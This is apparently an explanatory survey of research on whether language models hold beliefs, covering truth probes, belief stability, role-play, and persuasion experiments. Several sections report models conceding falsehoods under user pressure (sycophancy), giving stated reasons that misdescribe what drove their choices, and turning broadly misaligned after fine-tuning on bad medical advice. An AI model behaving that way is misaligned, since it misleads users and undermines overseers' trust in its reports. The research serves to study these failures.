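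This account makes belief depend on a model's history. Two models with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs if only one was trained for truthfulness, and inspecting their weights or activations wouldn't reveal the difference. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to a cruder version of the argument, that models don't know anything because their goal is to predict words. They point out that evolution selected humans for leaving offspring, and humans track the truth anyway because doing so helped. This is a good reply to anyone who infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. It doesn't fully answer Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that a text predictor might track the truth and deny only that falsehood would make its states defective.

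Hofweber and colleagues also define how strongly a model believes something. Ask it "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of every reply that agrees (A) and every reply that disagrees (D), and ignore the rest:

credence in *p* = A / (A + D)

If "yes" and its equivalents have a total probability of 70 per cent, "no" and its equivalents 20 per cent, and evasions 10 per cent, the credence is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78 per cent. The formula relies only on the model's answers, so it fails if the model lies. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report a deeper objection from Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who see no sound way to infer confidence in a claim from the probability of the words that express it.

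### Representation and instability

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) are more confident that language models have internal representations than that they have beliefs. They argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from philosophical theories of representation: internal states should carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and come from a process of selection such as training.

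Their main case is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers' classifiers could tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. That alone doesn't show that the model represents the board, because a classifier might read the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself. So the researchers edited the activations to flip a square, and the model's next move changed to suit the edited board. The model was evidently using the information the classifiers had found.

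On nearly every theory, beliefs must also work together with desires to produce action. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that this happens in language models inconclusive, because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals and beliefs. If a model outputs "yes" to a question and "no" to a rewording of it, we have no more reason to treat one answer as its belief than the other. Goldstein and Levinstein find the best signs of stable goals in how models play games.

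### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists think that a system has a belief when that belief is part of the best explanation of its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Levesque similarly defined a knowledge base by how it handles Ask and Tell. Millière and Buckner describe an especially strong version of interpretationism from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025), who argue that people can reliably recognise when someone is answering a question, and that they recognise chatbots as doing so. On their view, answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that a chatbot answers also justifies saying that it has beliefs and intentions. A critic will probably question whether chatbots answer in this sense, since a dictionary also supplies answers, and whether a chatbot does more than that is still in dispute.

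Interpretationism can explain instability better than a theory that takes each answer at face value. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden variable that any one output reflects only noisily. It presents the same case to a model in several different prompts and infers the underlying value from the responses. The paper tests this method on screening for chronic kidney disease, on Werewolf (a game in which players try to identify secret opponents), and on predicting the results of social science experiments. It concludes that, in such settings, belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do. Some of the variation between prompts may therefore be noise around a steady value. Still, a variable can be useful for prediction without matching any single item inside the model.

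A model may also be unable to report such a variable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options that differed in several graded attributes. They compared the attribute a model said mattered most with what its choices indicated. The choices were systematic, but the models could only partly report the pattern behind them, so asking a model what it believes isn't enough to find out.

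Researchers disagree about whether to look inside the model instead. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider internal methods too fragile and want to ground interpretation in behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein took the opposite view two years earlier. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and might not care about money. However, researchers can read every activation in a model, change any of them, and restart from exactly the same state, and they can't do any of this with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models behaved in too few ways to reveal stable beliefs. This argument is less convincing now that researchers can study models' medical decisions and strategic play.

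### Whether the words mean anything to the model

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a different objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that the speaker's intention determines whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. More generally, any string of letters could have meant something else, so a speaker needs some beliefs about what the words mean and some intention to use them that way. These attitudes can be implicit, without any conscious thought about linguistic conventions. For example, it is enough to have separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, one of which causes the speaker to say the sentence.

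Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even these. Software cuts text into tokens for efficiency, without regard to meaning, and gives "bat" the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. A transformer could equally process proteins or brain scans, and it receives no indication that its tokens are language. Training teaches it only which tokens follow which. In their example, a New Yorker explaining how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU recalls facts about subway lines and then expresses them. A model, they say, has no memories of Jackson Heights to recall, only statistics about tokens.

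The numbers that enter a model's first layer don't distinguish the animal "bat" from the cricket bat. Attention then mixes in information from earlier words, so by the middle layers "bat" can have very different activations in a text about caves than in one about cricket. Researchers can test whether those activations amount to two concepts. Whether a model has memories or only statistics about which tokens go together is also partly an empirical question. Meng and colleagues traced a model's answer "Seattle" back to its activations at the end of "Space Needle", which looks more like recalling something about a subject than consulting a list of which tokens go together.

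Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that words can get their reference from a community. If Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats it, she has said something false *about Peano*, even if she knows nothing else about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model gets its words from the same community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Saul Kripke's condition that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had allowed that such an intention might be necessary, but they thought it would have to be very undemanding and saw no clear argument that a model couldn't have it.

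Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, allow that a model may have thoughts but doubt that it reasons with them. They argue that if models think at all, one thought follows another only by association. They count a transition between thoughts as an inference if reasons can alter it, and as an association if only non-rational interventions can. The result for a language model therefore depends largely on whether an argument typed into a prompt counts as giving the model a reason.

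### How a truth probe works

Some of these disputes would be easier to settle if researchers could read from a model's activations whether it takes a statement to be true. They try to do this with truth probes. First they collect statements with known answers, such as "Paris is the capital of France" (true) and "Penguins can fly" (false). They run each through the model and save the activations at one layer for the final token, where attention has had the chance to bring together information from the whole statement. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight of its own, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

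P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but suppose there were only two. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −0.5, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the probe gives an 88 per cent probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0, and does not change the language model. The list w defines a direction. The further a statement's activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe gives that the statement is true.

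The last step is to test the probe on statements that weren't used to train it, preferably about other topics. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that Lennart Bürger and colleagues built in 2024 for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. With some extra processing, the probe correctly classified 94 per cent of clear truths and lies from the activations at layer 12. Information about truth is therefore available well before the model chooses a word.

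### Four criteria for a belief

Even an accurate probe might be detecting something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief, and a representation can meet each one to varying degrees.

| Criterion | What it requires | A case that meets it | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right about things the model should know | A probe scores over 80 per cent on common facts | The score falls to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test includes negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France" |
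| Coherence | The readings fit together logically, and rewording doesn't change them | "Paris is in France and Proust was French" gets the same reading with its halves swapped | "Seven is larger than two" reads as true, but "Two is smaller than seven" reads as false |
| Uniformity | One way of reading works across subjects | A direction found with sentences about cities also sorts sentences about plants | The direction is different for positive and negative sentences about cities |
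| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces its output | After researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain | A probe reads a state accurately, but changing the activations doesn't change the output |

The accuracy figures and the failure of uniformity are real results, while the umbrella, the numbers and the plants are illustrations. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, an earlier study by Levinstein and Herrmann, reported the accuracy figures after testing a method from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained probes on simple statements without negations. The probes still failed on negated statements when their training included some other negated sentences. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found the failure of uniformity.

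Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy in their criteria because true beliefs ought to help explain why models succeed. But researchers can only test accuracy on settled facts, which excludes "humans have free will" and most of what people would like to ask a model. They can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity across subjects is a practical requirement. A model could track the truth in a different way for every subject, but then nobody could use a probe trained on cities to read its beliefs about medicine.

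### What else a probe might be tracking

The standard objection to truth probes is that many properties correlate with truth in any usable set of statements. Most Westerners usually believe a clear, settled truth, scientists accept it, and anyone can check it online. A probe trained on such statements could detect any of these properties instead of truth and score just as well. Adding more statements doesn't help much, because researchers can label only those with settled answers.

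If a probe classifies the popular misconception "Goldfish have a memory of three seconds" as true, it may be tracking what people commonly say, or it may be tracking the model's beliefs and the model believes the myth. Coherence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because people who believe a claim mostly disbelieve its negation, so "most Westerners believe it" obeys roughly the same logical rules as truth.

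Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary probes classified falsehoods as true when they appeared only in the model's prompt. A probe that tracked the most common claims on the internet would not do this, so the experiments rule out that simple explanation. The probes might still track what the current text treats as true, which is also different from what the model believes. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that probes do not pick out concepts at all, and instead relates their scores to the answers a model gives.

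A more demanding test is whether changing one reading also changes related ones. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) moves the activations of a premise along the truth direction and checks whether the reading of a related hypothesis changes as it should. For example, moving "the shop opens at nine" towards true should make "the shop is open at ten" read as more likely. Something that only correlated with truth by chance probably wouldn't show this pattern. The paper also found that irrelevant text can affect the readings, although a belief about the shop shouldn't depend on such text.

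### Changing activations to test for use

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the activations and see what the model does. In a simple version, they subtract a multiple of the probe's direction while the model reads a true statement:

h′ = h − αw

The number α sets how far the activations move towards "false". The model then continues its computation from h′ instead of the original activations. Marks and Tegmark made changes of this kind while models judged whether statements were true or false. The models then treated true statements as false and false ones as true, which is good evidence that the direction affects this judgement. It is weaker evidence that the same direction affects other tasks, such as explaining a route or writing code.

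An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a change that makes a model more likely to say "elephant" but no more likely to say "no", which means the change has disturbed something besides truth. *A Necessity Check for Linear Safety Probes* points out that adding a direction shows only that it is enough to change the output. To show that the model depends on the direction, researchers have to remove it and see whether the behaviour goes away.

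Some probes completely fail the test of whether the model uses what they read. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between unseen states and emit a visible symbol at each step. An ideal observer would update a probability for each hidden state after every symbol, so the correct belief is known exactly. Probes could read this belief accurately from the activations of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, but replacing the whole set of activations at a position did not change the model's predictions in the expected way. The probe results alone would have suggested a belief that seemed to play no part in the model's predictions.

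### The four criteria applied together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to transformer models. They trained linear probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on the outputs of individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which collect different information from earlier words. They checked the probes against controls to avoid crediting the model with something the probe had learned by itself.

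Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think these findings support attributing beliefs to models under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires little more than that a state play roughly the role of a belief.

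This is the best evidence so far that the four criteria can all be met at once, and it goes against the negative results on earlier probes. Some of the improvement may come from larger models. In a comment on *How Well Do Truth Probes Generalise?*, a researcher who worked on the city sentences reported that truth probes seemed to carry over to new kinds of statement better in larger versions of LLaMA-2. The moderate coherence is a more serious problem than moderate accuracy would be. A model can be ignorant and still have beliefs, but if the probe's readings for a statement and its negation don't fit together, it is unclear which belief they reveal. But people's beliefs aren't fully coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make talk of belief useful.

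### What a successful probe establishes

If a probe met all four criteria, the model's epistemic state would be partly inspectable. Someone with access to the activations could find out whether the model takes a given statement to be true without relying on its answer, but only for the statements they thought to test.

The probe would not show that the state is explicit. A model will probably treat "There is a piano on the Moon" as false, but training need not have stored that as a separate item. The model may infer it from other information when it reads the sentence, and the probe would give the same reading either way. Researchers can flip the reading for one statement, but this changes how the model handles the statement in that run and leaves the weights that produced the original reading unchanged.

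A probe doesn't establish that an internal state persists, because the model computes its activations afresh for each text. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately left change over time out of their criteria. If the same statement gets the same reading in a thousand conversations, something in the weights presumably accounts for it, but showing that consistency takes repeated testing, not a single successful probe. A probe also doesn't show that knowledge is separate from the procedures that use it. Meeting the use criterion shows that the two are connected, but not whether engineers could replace one without disturbing the other.

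### Chalmers's proposal to log thoughts

David Chalmers wants something much closer to a readable epistemic state. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he challenges researchers to build "thought logging" systems that record all of an AI system's relevant propositional attitudes over time. A propositional attitude is a stance, such as belief or desire, towards something that could be true. Millière and Buckner explain that Chalmers proposes using "generalized" attitudes, which leave out whatever is peculiar to humans, so that researchers don't first have to settle whether models have minds.

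In a conversation about Ana, a log might record that the model is 90 per cent confident that the shop opens at nine and has the goal of telling the user when Ana starts work. If the user then said that the website was out of date, the log should show the confidence falling, and perhaps a new goal of checking the opening time. Doyle's program would need no special tools to log its beliefs, because its nodes and reasons already record them.

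Current methods fall well short of this for language models. Someone has to supply the proposition that a probe tests, but producing a log requires discovering which propositions the model is using. Sparse autoencoders can find features without being told what to look for, but these usually stand for concepts, such as "shop" or "nine", and a list of active concepts doesn't show how they are related. For example, "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop closes at nine" share most of their concepts.

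A log also has to distinguish between attitudes. One built on Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probes would record some falsehoods as firm beliefs even though the model drops them when challenged. A model can also write down reasons that played no part in its answer, so its written reasoning may not be an accurate log, even though its whole sentences, in order, look like one.

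## Whether a model's beliefs stay stable and fit together

A log of a model's beliefs would be of little use if its entries changed whenever someone rephrased a question. A persistent belief also has to stay the same when a user insists it is wrong or the model takes on a different role, though it should still change in response to good evidence. Its stability may depend partly on the model's other beliefs.

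### Stability among a model's other beliefs

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from an idea of the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. On Leitgeb's account, an agent should be able to take as given any one proposition it doesn't disbelieve, and its beliefs should all remain probable enough to count as beliefs. This test is all or nothing, so they turn it into a score, called graded belief stability. The score is the share of those propositions that leave the belief above its threshold:

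γ(P) = (number of propositions x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of propositions in X)

P is the belief, and X contains every other proposition that the model believes or is undecided about. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief.

Suppose a model gives "the shop opens at nine" and "Ana works at the shop" a probability of 80 per cent each, and the threshold for belief is 60 per cent. The model also believes that the website lists nine and that Ana starts at nine, but is undecided about whether the website is out of date.

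| Taken as given | Probability that the shop opens at nine | Probability that Ana works there |
|---|---|---|
| The other of the two beliefs | 80% | 80% |
| The website lists nine | 85% | 80% |
| Ana starts at nine | 90% | 85% |
| The website is out of date | 50% | 80% |
| Graded stability | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1 |

The two beliefs are equally strong, but the one about the opening time is more fragile because it depends on a source that might be unreliable.

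To apply the formula to real models, Dies and colleagues trained a truth probe to classify statements as true, false or neither. The "neither" examples were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They counted a statement as a belief if the probe classified it as true, and as undecided if the probe classified it as neither. They set the threshold at the lowest probability of truth among the beliefs. To estimate Pr(P | x), they trained another probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P".

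They tested 12 open chat models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, all released between February 2024 and March 2025, on three subjects.

| Subject | Mean stability (median of 12 models) | Distance from coherence (median of 12 models) | Models whose less stable beliefs moved more under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.88 | 0.015 | 10 of 12 |
| What drugs treat | 0.71 | 0.052 | 10 of 12 |
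| Definitions of words | 0.74 | 0.062 | 10 of 12 |

The readings for P, x and "Given x, P" are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all three. The distance from coherence measures how far they are from meeting this condition. In every setting, at most 0.21 per cent of pairs were exactly coherent, but most came close. A distance of 0.015 means each probability would typically need to move by about 1.5 percentage points to make the set coherent.

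The strength of a belief accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. To test whether the remaining variation affected the model's behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that were equally strong but differed in stability. They asked the model whether each belief was true or false, challenged its answer three times, and measured how much the probability of its first answer changed at each step. The probability changed more on average for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in just 11 combinations. The measure counts changes in either direction, so a belief could score high because the model became more confident in it.

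The same statements tended to be unusually fragile across different models, even after allowing for how strongly each model believed them. This could mean that the models organise their knowledge in similar ways. Dies and colleagues warn that it could also come from the statements themselves or from the measuring method, because every model was tested on the same statements with the same kind of probe.

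The method's logic probably lowers the scores. It treats "Given x, P" as neither true nor false when x is false, and only the probability that the statement is *true* counts towards stability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80 per cent to P and 70 per cent to x, which is unrelated to P. "Given x, P" is then true with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. With a threshold of 60 per cent, P fails, although x is no evidence against it. Dies and colleagues chose this rule so that a shift from "true" to "neither" would count against a belief. When they tried a second method that leaves out the "neither" cases, the scores bunched up near 1, though the two methods ranked beliefs in broadly similar ways. The score is therefore more useful for comparing beliefs than for measuring how stable any one of them is.

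A simpler method uses only a model's answers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, such as who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When they added misleading context, such as a report that six other AI agents had given the same wrong name, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent. Repeating a question is evidently a poor way to test whether a belief will survive misleading context.

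They then asked about related facts. Each answer's score was the model's accuracy on the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of its accuracy on the neighbouring ones, so one bad failure lowered the score sharply. In a milder test of peer pressure, Qwen3 stayed right 82.4 per cent of the time on the 35 per cent of facts with the best-known neighbours, and 70.8 per cent of the time on the 35 per cent with the worst-known. The three other models showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that related knowledge supports a belief, though a model may just know more about subjects that appeared more often in its training text.

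### Beliefs held in a role

A chatbot that says the Earth orbits the Sun will say the opposite if asked to play Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a role changes anything besides the model's words. The roles were ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from past eras. For each role, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

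They put models into these roles in several ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the character. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character. Open Character Training went further, training the model to prefer the character's answers to its own and then to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they also trained models on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment).

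The probe readings are scaled so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. In the behavioural tests, the researchers presented a false claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift towards true, Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards true, Qwen3 8B | Falsehoods defended, Llama | Falsehoods defended, Qwen | Falsehoods used in reasoning, Llama |
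|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% | 17% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 0.09 | 62% | 42% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 43% | 82% |

Prompting and persona fine-tuning changed what the models said but hardly changed the probe readings. Fine-tuned models answered questions about their name, era and occupation in character 98 per cent of the time. A model fine-tuned to play Darwin often withdrew its claim about the aether when challenged, but kept talking as Darwin.

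Emergent misalignment changed both the readings and the behaviour, even though only 6 per cent of the misaligned Llama's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. The table shows the shifts for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible, where the effect was largest. The roles involved different falsehoods, mostly outdated science and opinion, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the subject. Sturgeon and colleagues did rule out the amount of training as an explanation, because character training with the same amount of data had a smaller effect.

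After Open Character Training, Llama defended the character's falsehoods slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its own, but the probe shift was less than half as large. Judged by behaviour alone, the two would look similar. Deeper training also complicated the probing by rotating the direction that separates true from false, so the researchers had to fit a new probe to each trained model. They accept that a probe may track how plausible a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. Still, the persona models defended claims with higher probe scores more often, about 27 per cent of the time for claims one standard deviation above the mean and 7 per cent for claims one standard deviation below it.

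The ordinary assistant might itself be a role, in which case a model would answer as it expects "Qwen3" or "Claude" to answer. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this by training Qwen3-32B on documents that say both that Qwen3 believes a claim and that the claim is false. The model then acted to a moderate extent as though the claim were true when the belief was harmless, and much less when it would harm the user. Putting the same information in the prompt had no effect. So what a model learns in training about its own character can have a limited effect on which claims it acts on.

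### Arguing models out of plain facts

Some human beliefs are so central that people keep them even when they lose the argument. Someone who can't refute a proof that motion is impossible will still believe that things move. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for similar beliefs in 16 chatbots, eight available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They tried to persuade each one of five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5.

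They used four kinds of pressure over as many as 20 turns, without offering evidence for any of these falsehoods. They told the model that it only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, appealed to friendship and trust, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised the way it argued. A model failed if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement in any of five runs.

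Every model failed at least once. The older ones usually gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough to move them. Several newer ones resisted those appeals but conceded that they couldn't prove their own reasoning was sound, and therefore that they couldn't rule out the falsehood. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated even arithmetic as a claim to defend with arguments, and gave it up when they ran out of arguments.

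The standard is strict. A model that fails one of five runs is scored the same as one that fails all five, and the paper doesn't report how often each model failed. Suspending judgement also counts the same as agreeing that the Earth is flat, although someone can grant a sceptic that nobody can be certain of the Moon landing without believing it was faked.

In a supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave way on all five falsehoods, while the larger GPT-5.2 did not give way in any of 65 turns. They then gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality and challenged it about the Moon landing with prolonged philosophical argument and personal attacks. It eventually wrote that it had no justified degree of belief in the landing and that, if forced to give a number, it would give 50 per cent. They infer that its earlier firmness was a rhetorical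 habit that a change of personality could remove, and not a stable view of the world.

That inference is weak because it relies on one topic, and the model withheld judgement without ever saying that the landing was fake. The model was persuaded by the argument that it can't verify its own reliability without circular reasoning. According to the later version of the paper, arguments of this kind also worked on newer models without the friendly personality. The personality may have made GPT-5.2 easier to persuade, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the argument's.

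### Consistency when no answer is wrong

Inconsistent answers can come from poor reasoning as well as from unstable beliefs. A model that changes its answer halfway through a hard problem may just be correcting a mistake. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. Because no choice is wrong, the test can check whether a model's belief stays the same as the text grows without also measuring its skill. Larger size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also led to more logical failures, so a model's beliefs can become more stable while it gets worse at drawing conclusions from them.

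*From Drift to Coherence* asks models the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, producing one long sequence of answers. A model's own answers give it no new evidence, so a coherent reasoner's probabilities shouldn't drift in any predictable direction. The models' probabilities did drift at first, then settled into a coherent pattern. This makes it harder to say what a model's credence is, because the first answer and the settled one can differ and most users see only the first.

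Even a model with steady priorities may describe them badly, as Freedman and Toni found when they compared models' choices with their stated reasons. The options were drugs, policies or software products, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. From thousands of choices by eight versions of four small models, they estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

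log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on one attribute, and each b is the estimated weight of that attribute. The inferred reason for the predicted choice is the attribute whose b × d favours that choice most.

The formula correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named as most important matched the inferred reason only 61.0 per cent of the time. Many of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In three of the settings, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the prompt in cases where the stated and inferred reasons differed. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, against 36.0 per cent for the stated one, so the formula was the better guide to what affected the choice in these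 cases.

The priorities were not fixed, though. When the same problem was repeated with the attributes reordered or the options swapped, two choices agreed only about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for coin flips. Freedman and Toni describe the priorities as probabilistic and local to one kind of decision, which falls well short of a lasting belief.

### Keeping the user's belief apart from the fact

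A model talking to someone with false beliefs has to keep track of those beliefs without adopting them. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested this with KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about what is true, what people know and what people believe. If a user says "I believe that the shop opens at ten. Do I believe that the shop opens at ten?", the correct answer is yes, whatever time the shop opens.

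When asked whether a user held a belief, many of the 24 models tested answered wrongly if the belief was false, often because they corrected the fact instead of answering the question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent on true beliefs to 64.4 per cent on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. The models did much better when the false belief was a third person's. The newer ones confirmed that the person held it 95 per cent of the time, compared with 62.6 per cent when the belief was the user's own.

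GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. The kind of error is still informative because it is the opposite of giving in to the user. GPT-4o could insist on a fact when asked only about the user's opinion, but in the study of core beliefs it agreed that the Earth is flat after some coaxing in which the user asked it to show trust. Dietterich's proposed situation model, which records the user's beliefs as well as the system's own, could help prevent this confusion.

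### Unstable beliefs or agreeable answers

When a model drops a true claim under pressure, its belief may have changed, or it may still treat the claim as true internally but give the answer the user seems to want because its training favours such answers. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. Sokol and colleagues cite a study by Mrinank Sharma and others that found it across chatbots trained on human ratings, probably because the raters preferred agreeable answers.

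Reading a model's activations just before and just after it gives way would be the most direct way to tell a change of belief from a change of words. Sokol and colleagues suggest this experiment but didn't run it. Sturgeon and colleagues' study of role-play comes closest, since prompted and fine-tuned models asserted falsehoods while their probe readings barely moved. Giving in to any pushback would not explain why the models withdrew those falsehoods when challenged, because, faced with the same challenge, the fine-tuned Llama defended 64.9 per cent of true claims that the character would have accepted, compared with 14.2 per cent of the false ones. In role-play, at least, the better explanation is that a model's belief stays stable while its words change.

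Some of the conversations about core beliefs give similar evidence. Google's Gemini 3 Pro said that evolution is false. When the user asked it to repeat this without caveats, it refused and retracted its earlier answer, though it had received no new evidence in between. It had apparently kept its original view through the turns in which it said the opposite.

Models' judgements can also change without sycophancy. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), 21 open models judged true statements after reading a list of 100 statements about invented things. The prompt contained no challenge to the facts and no request for agreement. The typical model stopped accepting about half of the city facts it had judged true without the list. The figure was 27 per cent when the list was about fictional places that the model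 had probably read about, such as Bikini Bottom. The unfamiliar names may have led the models to treat the questions as being about an imaginary world, or the list may simply have disrupted their judgement.

In the same study, probe readings changed for fewer than 8 per cent of statements, but this figure and the one for changed answers come from different manipulations. For the probes, Dies, Maynard and colleagues didn't show the model the list. Instead, they retrained the probe with the invented statements labelled as true and checked whether it still classified the real facts as true. The result shows that the model represents real facts and invented statements quite differently, but it doesn't show whether the model's internal beliefs stayed stable when the list changed its answers.

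The newer chatbots' resistance to appeals to friendship is also hard to explain if they give in simply to please the user. They gave in mainly to arguments they couldn't rebut, which suggests that their training taught them to concede a point once they have no reply. A person can say "I can't answer that, but I still think you're wrong", but Sokol and colleagues report that no model did this at the point where it gave in.

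They did not test people in the same conversations, but they predict that people would more often concede the argument and keep the belief, and that those who did change their minds would do so for more varied reasons. People also yield to pressure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues modelled their test of peer pressure on Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people often agreed with a group's plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. Some of Asch's participants said afterwards that they had known the group was wrong, so agreeing with a wrong answer in public doesn't show that someone never believed the right one.

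## What a chatbot carries over from one turn to the next

In the experiments on pressure and persuasion, the model received the whole conversation again each time it answered, and little else. A language model does nothing between messages, and a conversation normally leaves its weights unchanged, so it can carry over only what the software passes back to it. If a user asks a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret, the number may not be stored anywhere.

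### Text and cached activations

A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's complete reply. OpenAI tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, a developer's program resends the earlier messages and replies with the new message, or has OpenAI store them and add them automatically. Either way, OpenAI charges for the earlier text again as input. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and longer if they belong to a stored conversation.

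The software also keeps a cache of the activations it has already computed, and it can often reuse them on the next turn, because they don't change when more text follows. The software can recompute them from the text, apart from small rounding differences, so deleting the cache only causes a delay. The cache is therefore not a private memory, even though it holds many numbers that the user never sees. It is also valid only while the earlier text stays the same. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that dropping hidden reasoning from a conversation changes what the cache should contain from that point onward.

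A chatbot can still seem to remember a choice it never wrote down, because it can make the same choice again whenever that choice follows from the text. Suppose a certain opening message always leads a model to favour the number seven. The model will compute the same preference on each later turn because it reads the same opening message each time.

Chance plays a role only when the software picks a token from the model's probabilities, and that token is the only record of the choice. If a model writes "galaxy" as its secret word in its hidden reasoning and the software then deletes the reasoning, the choice is lost. If the model writes only "I've thought of a word", the software has randomly chosen how to phrase that sentence but has not chosen a secret word.

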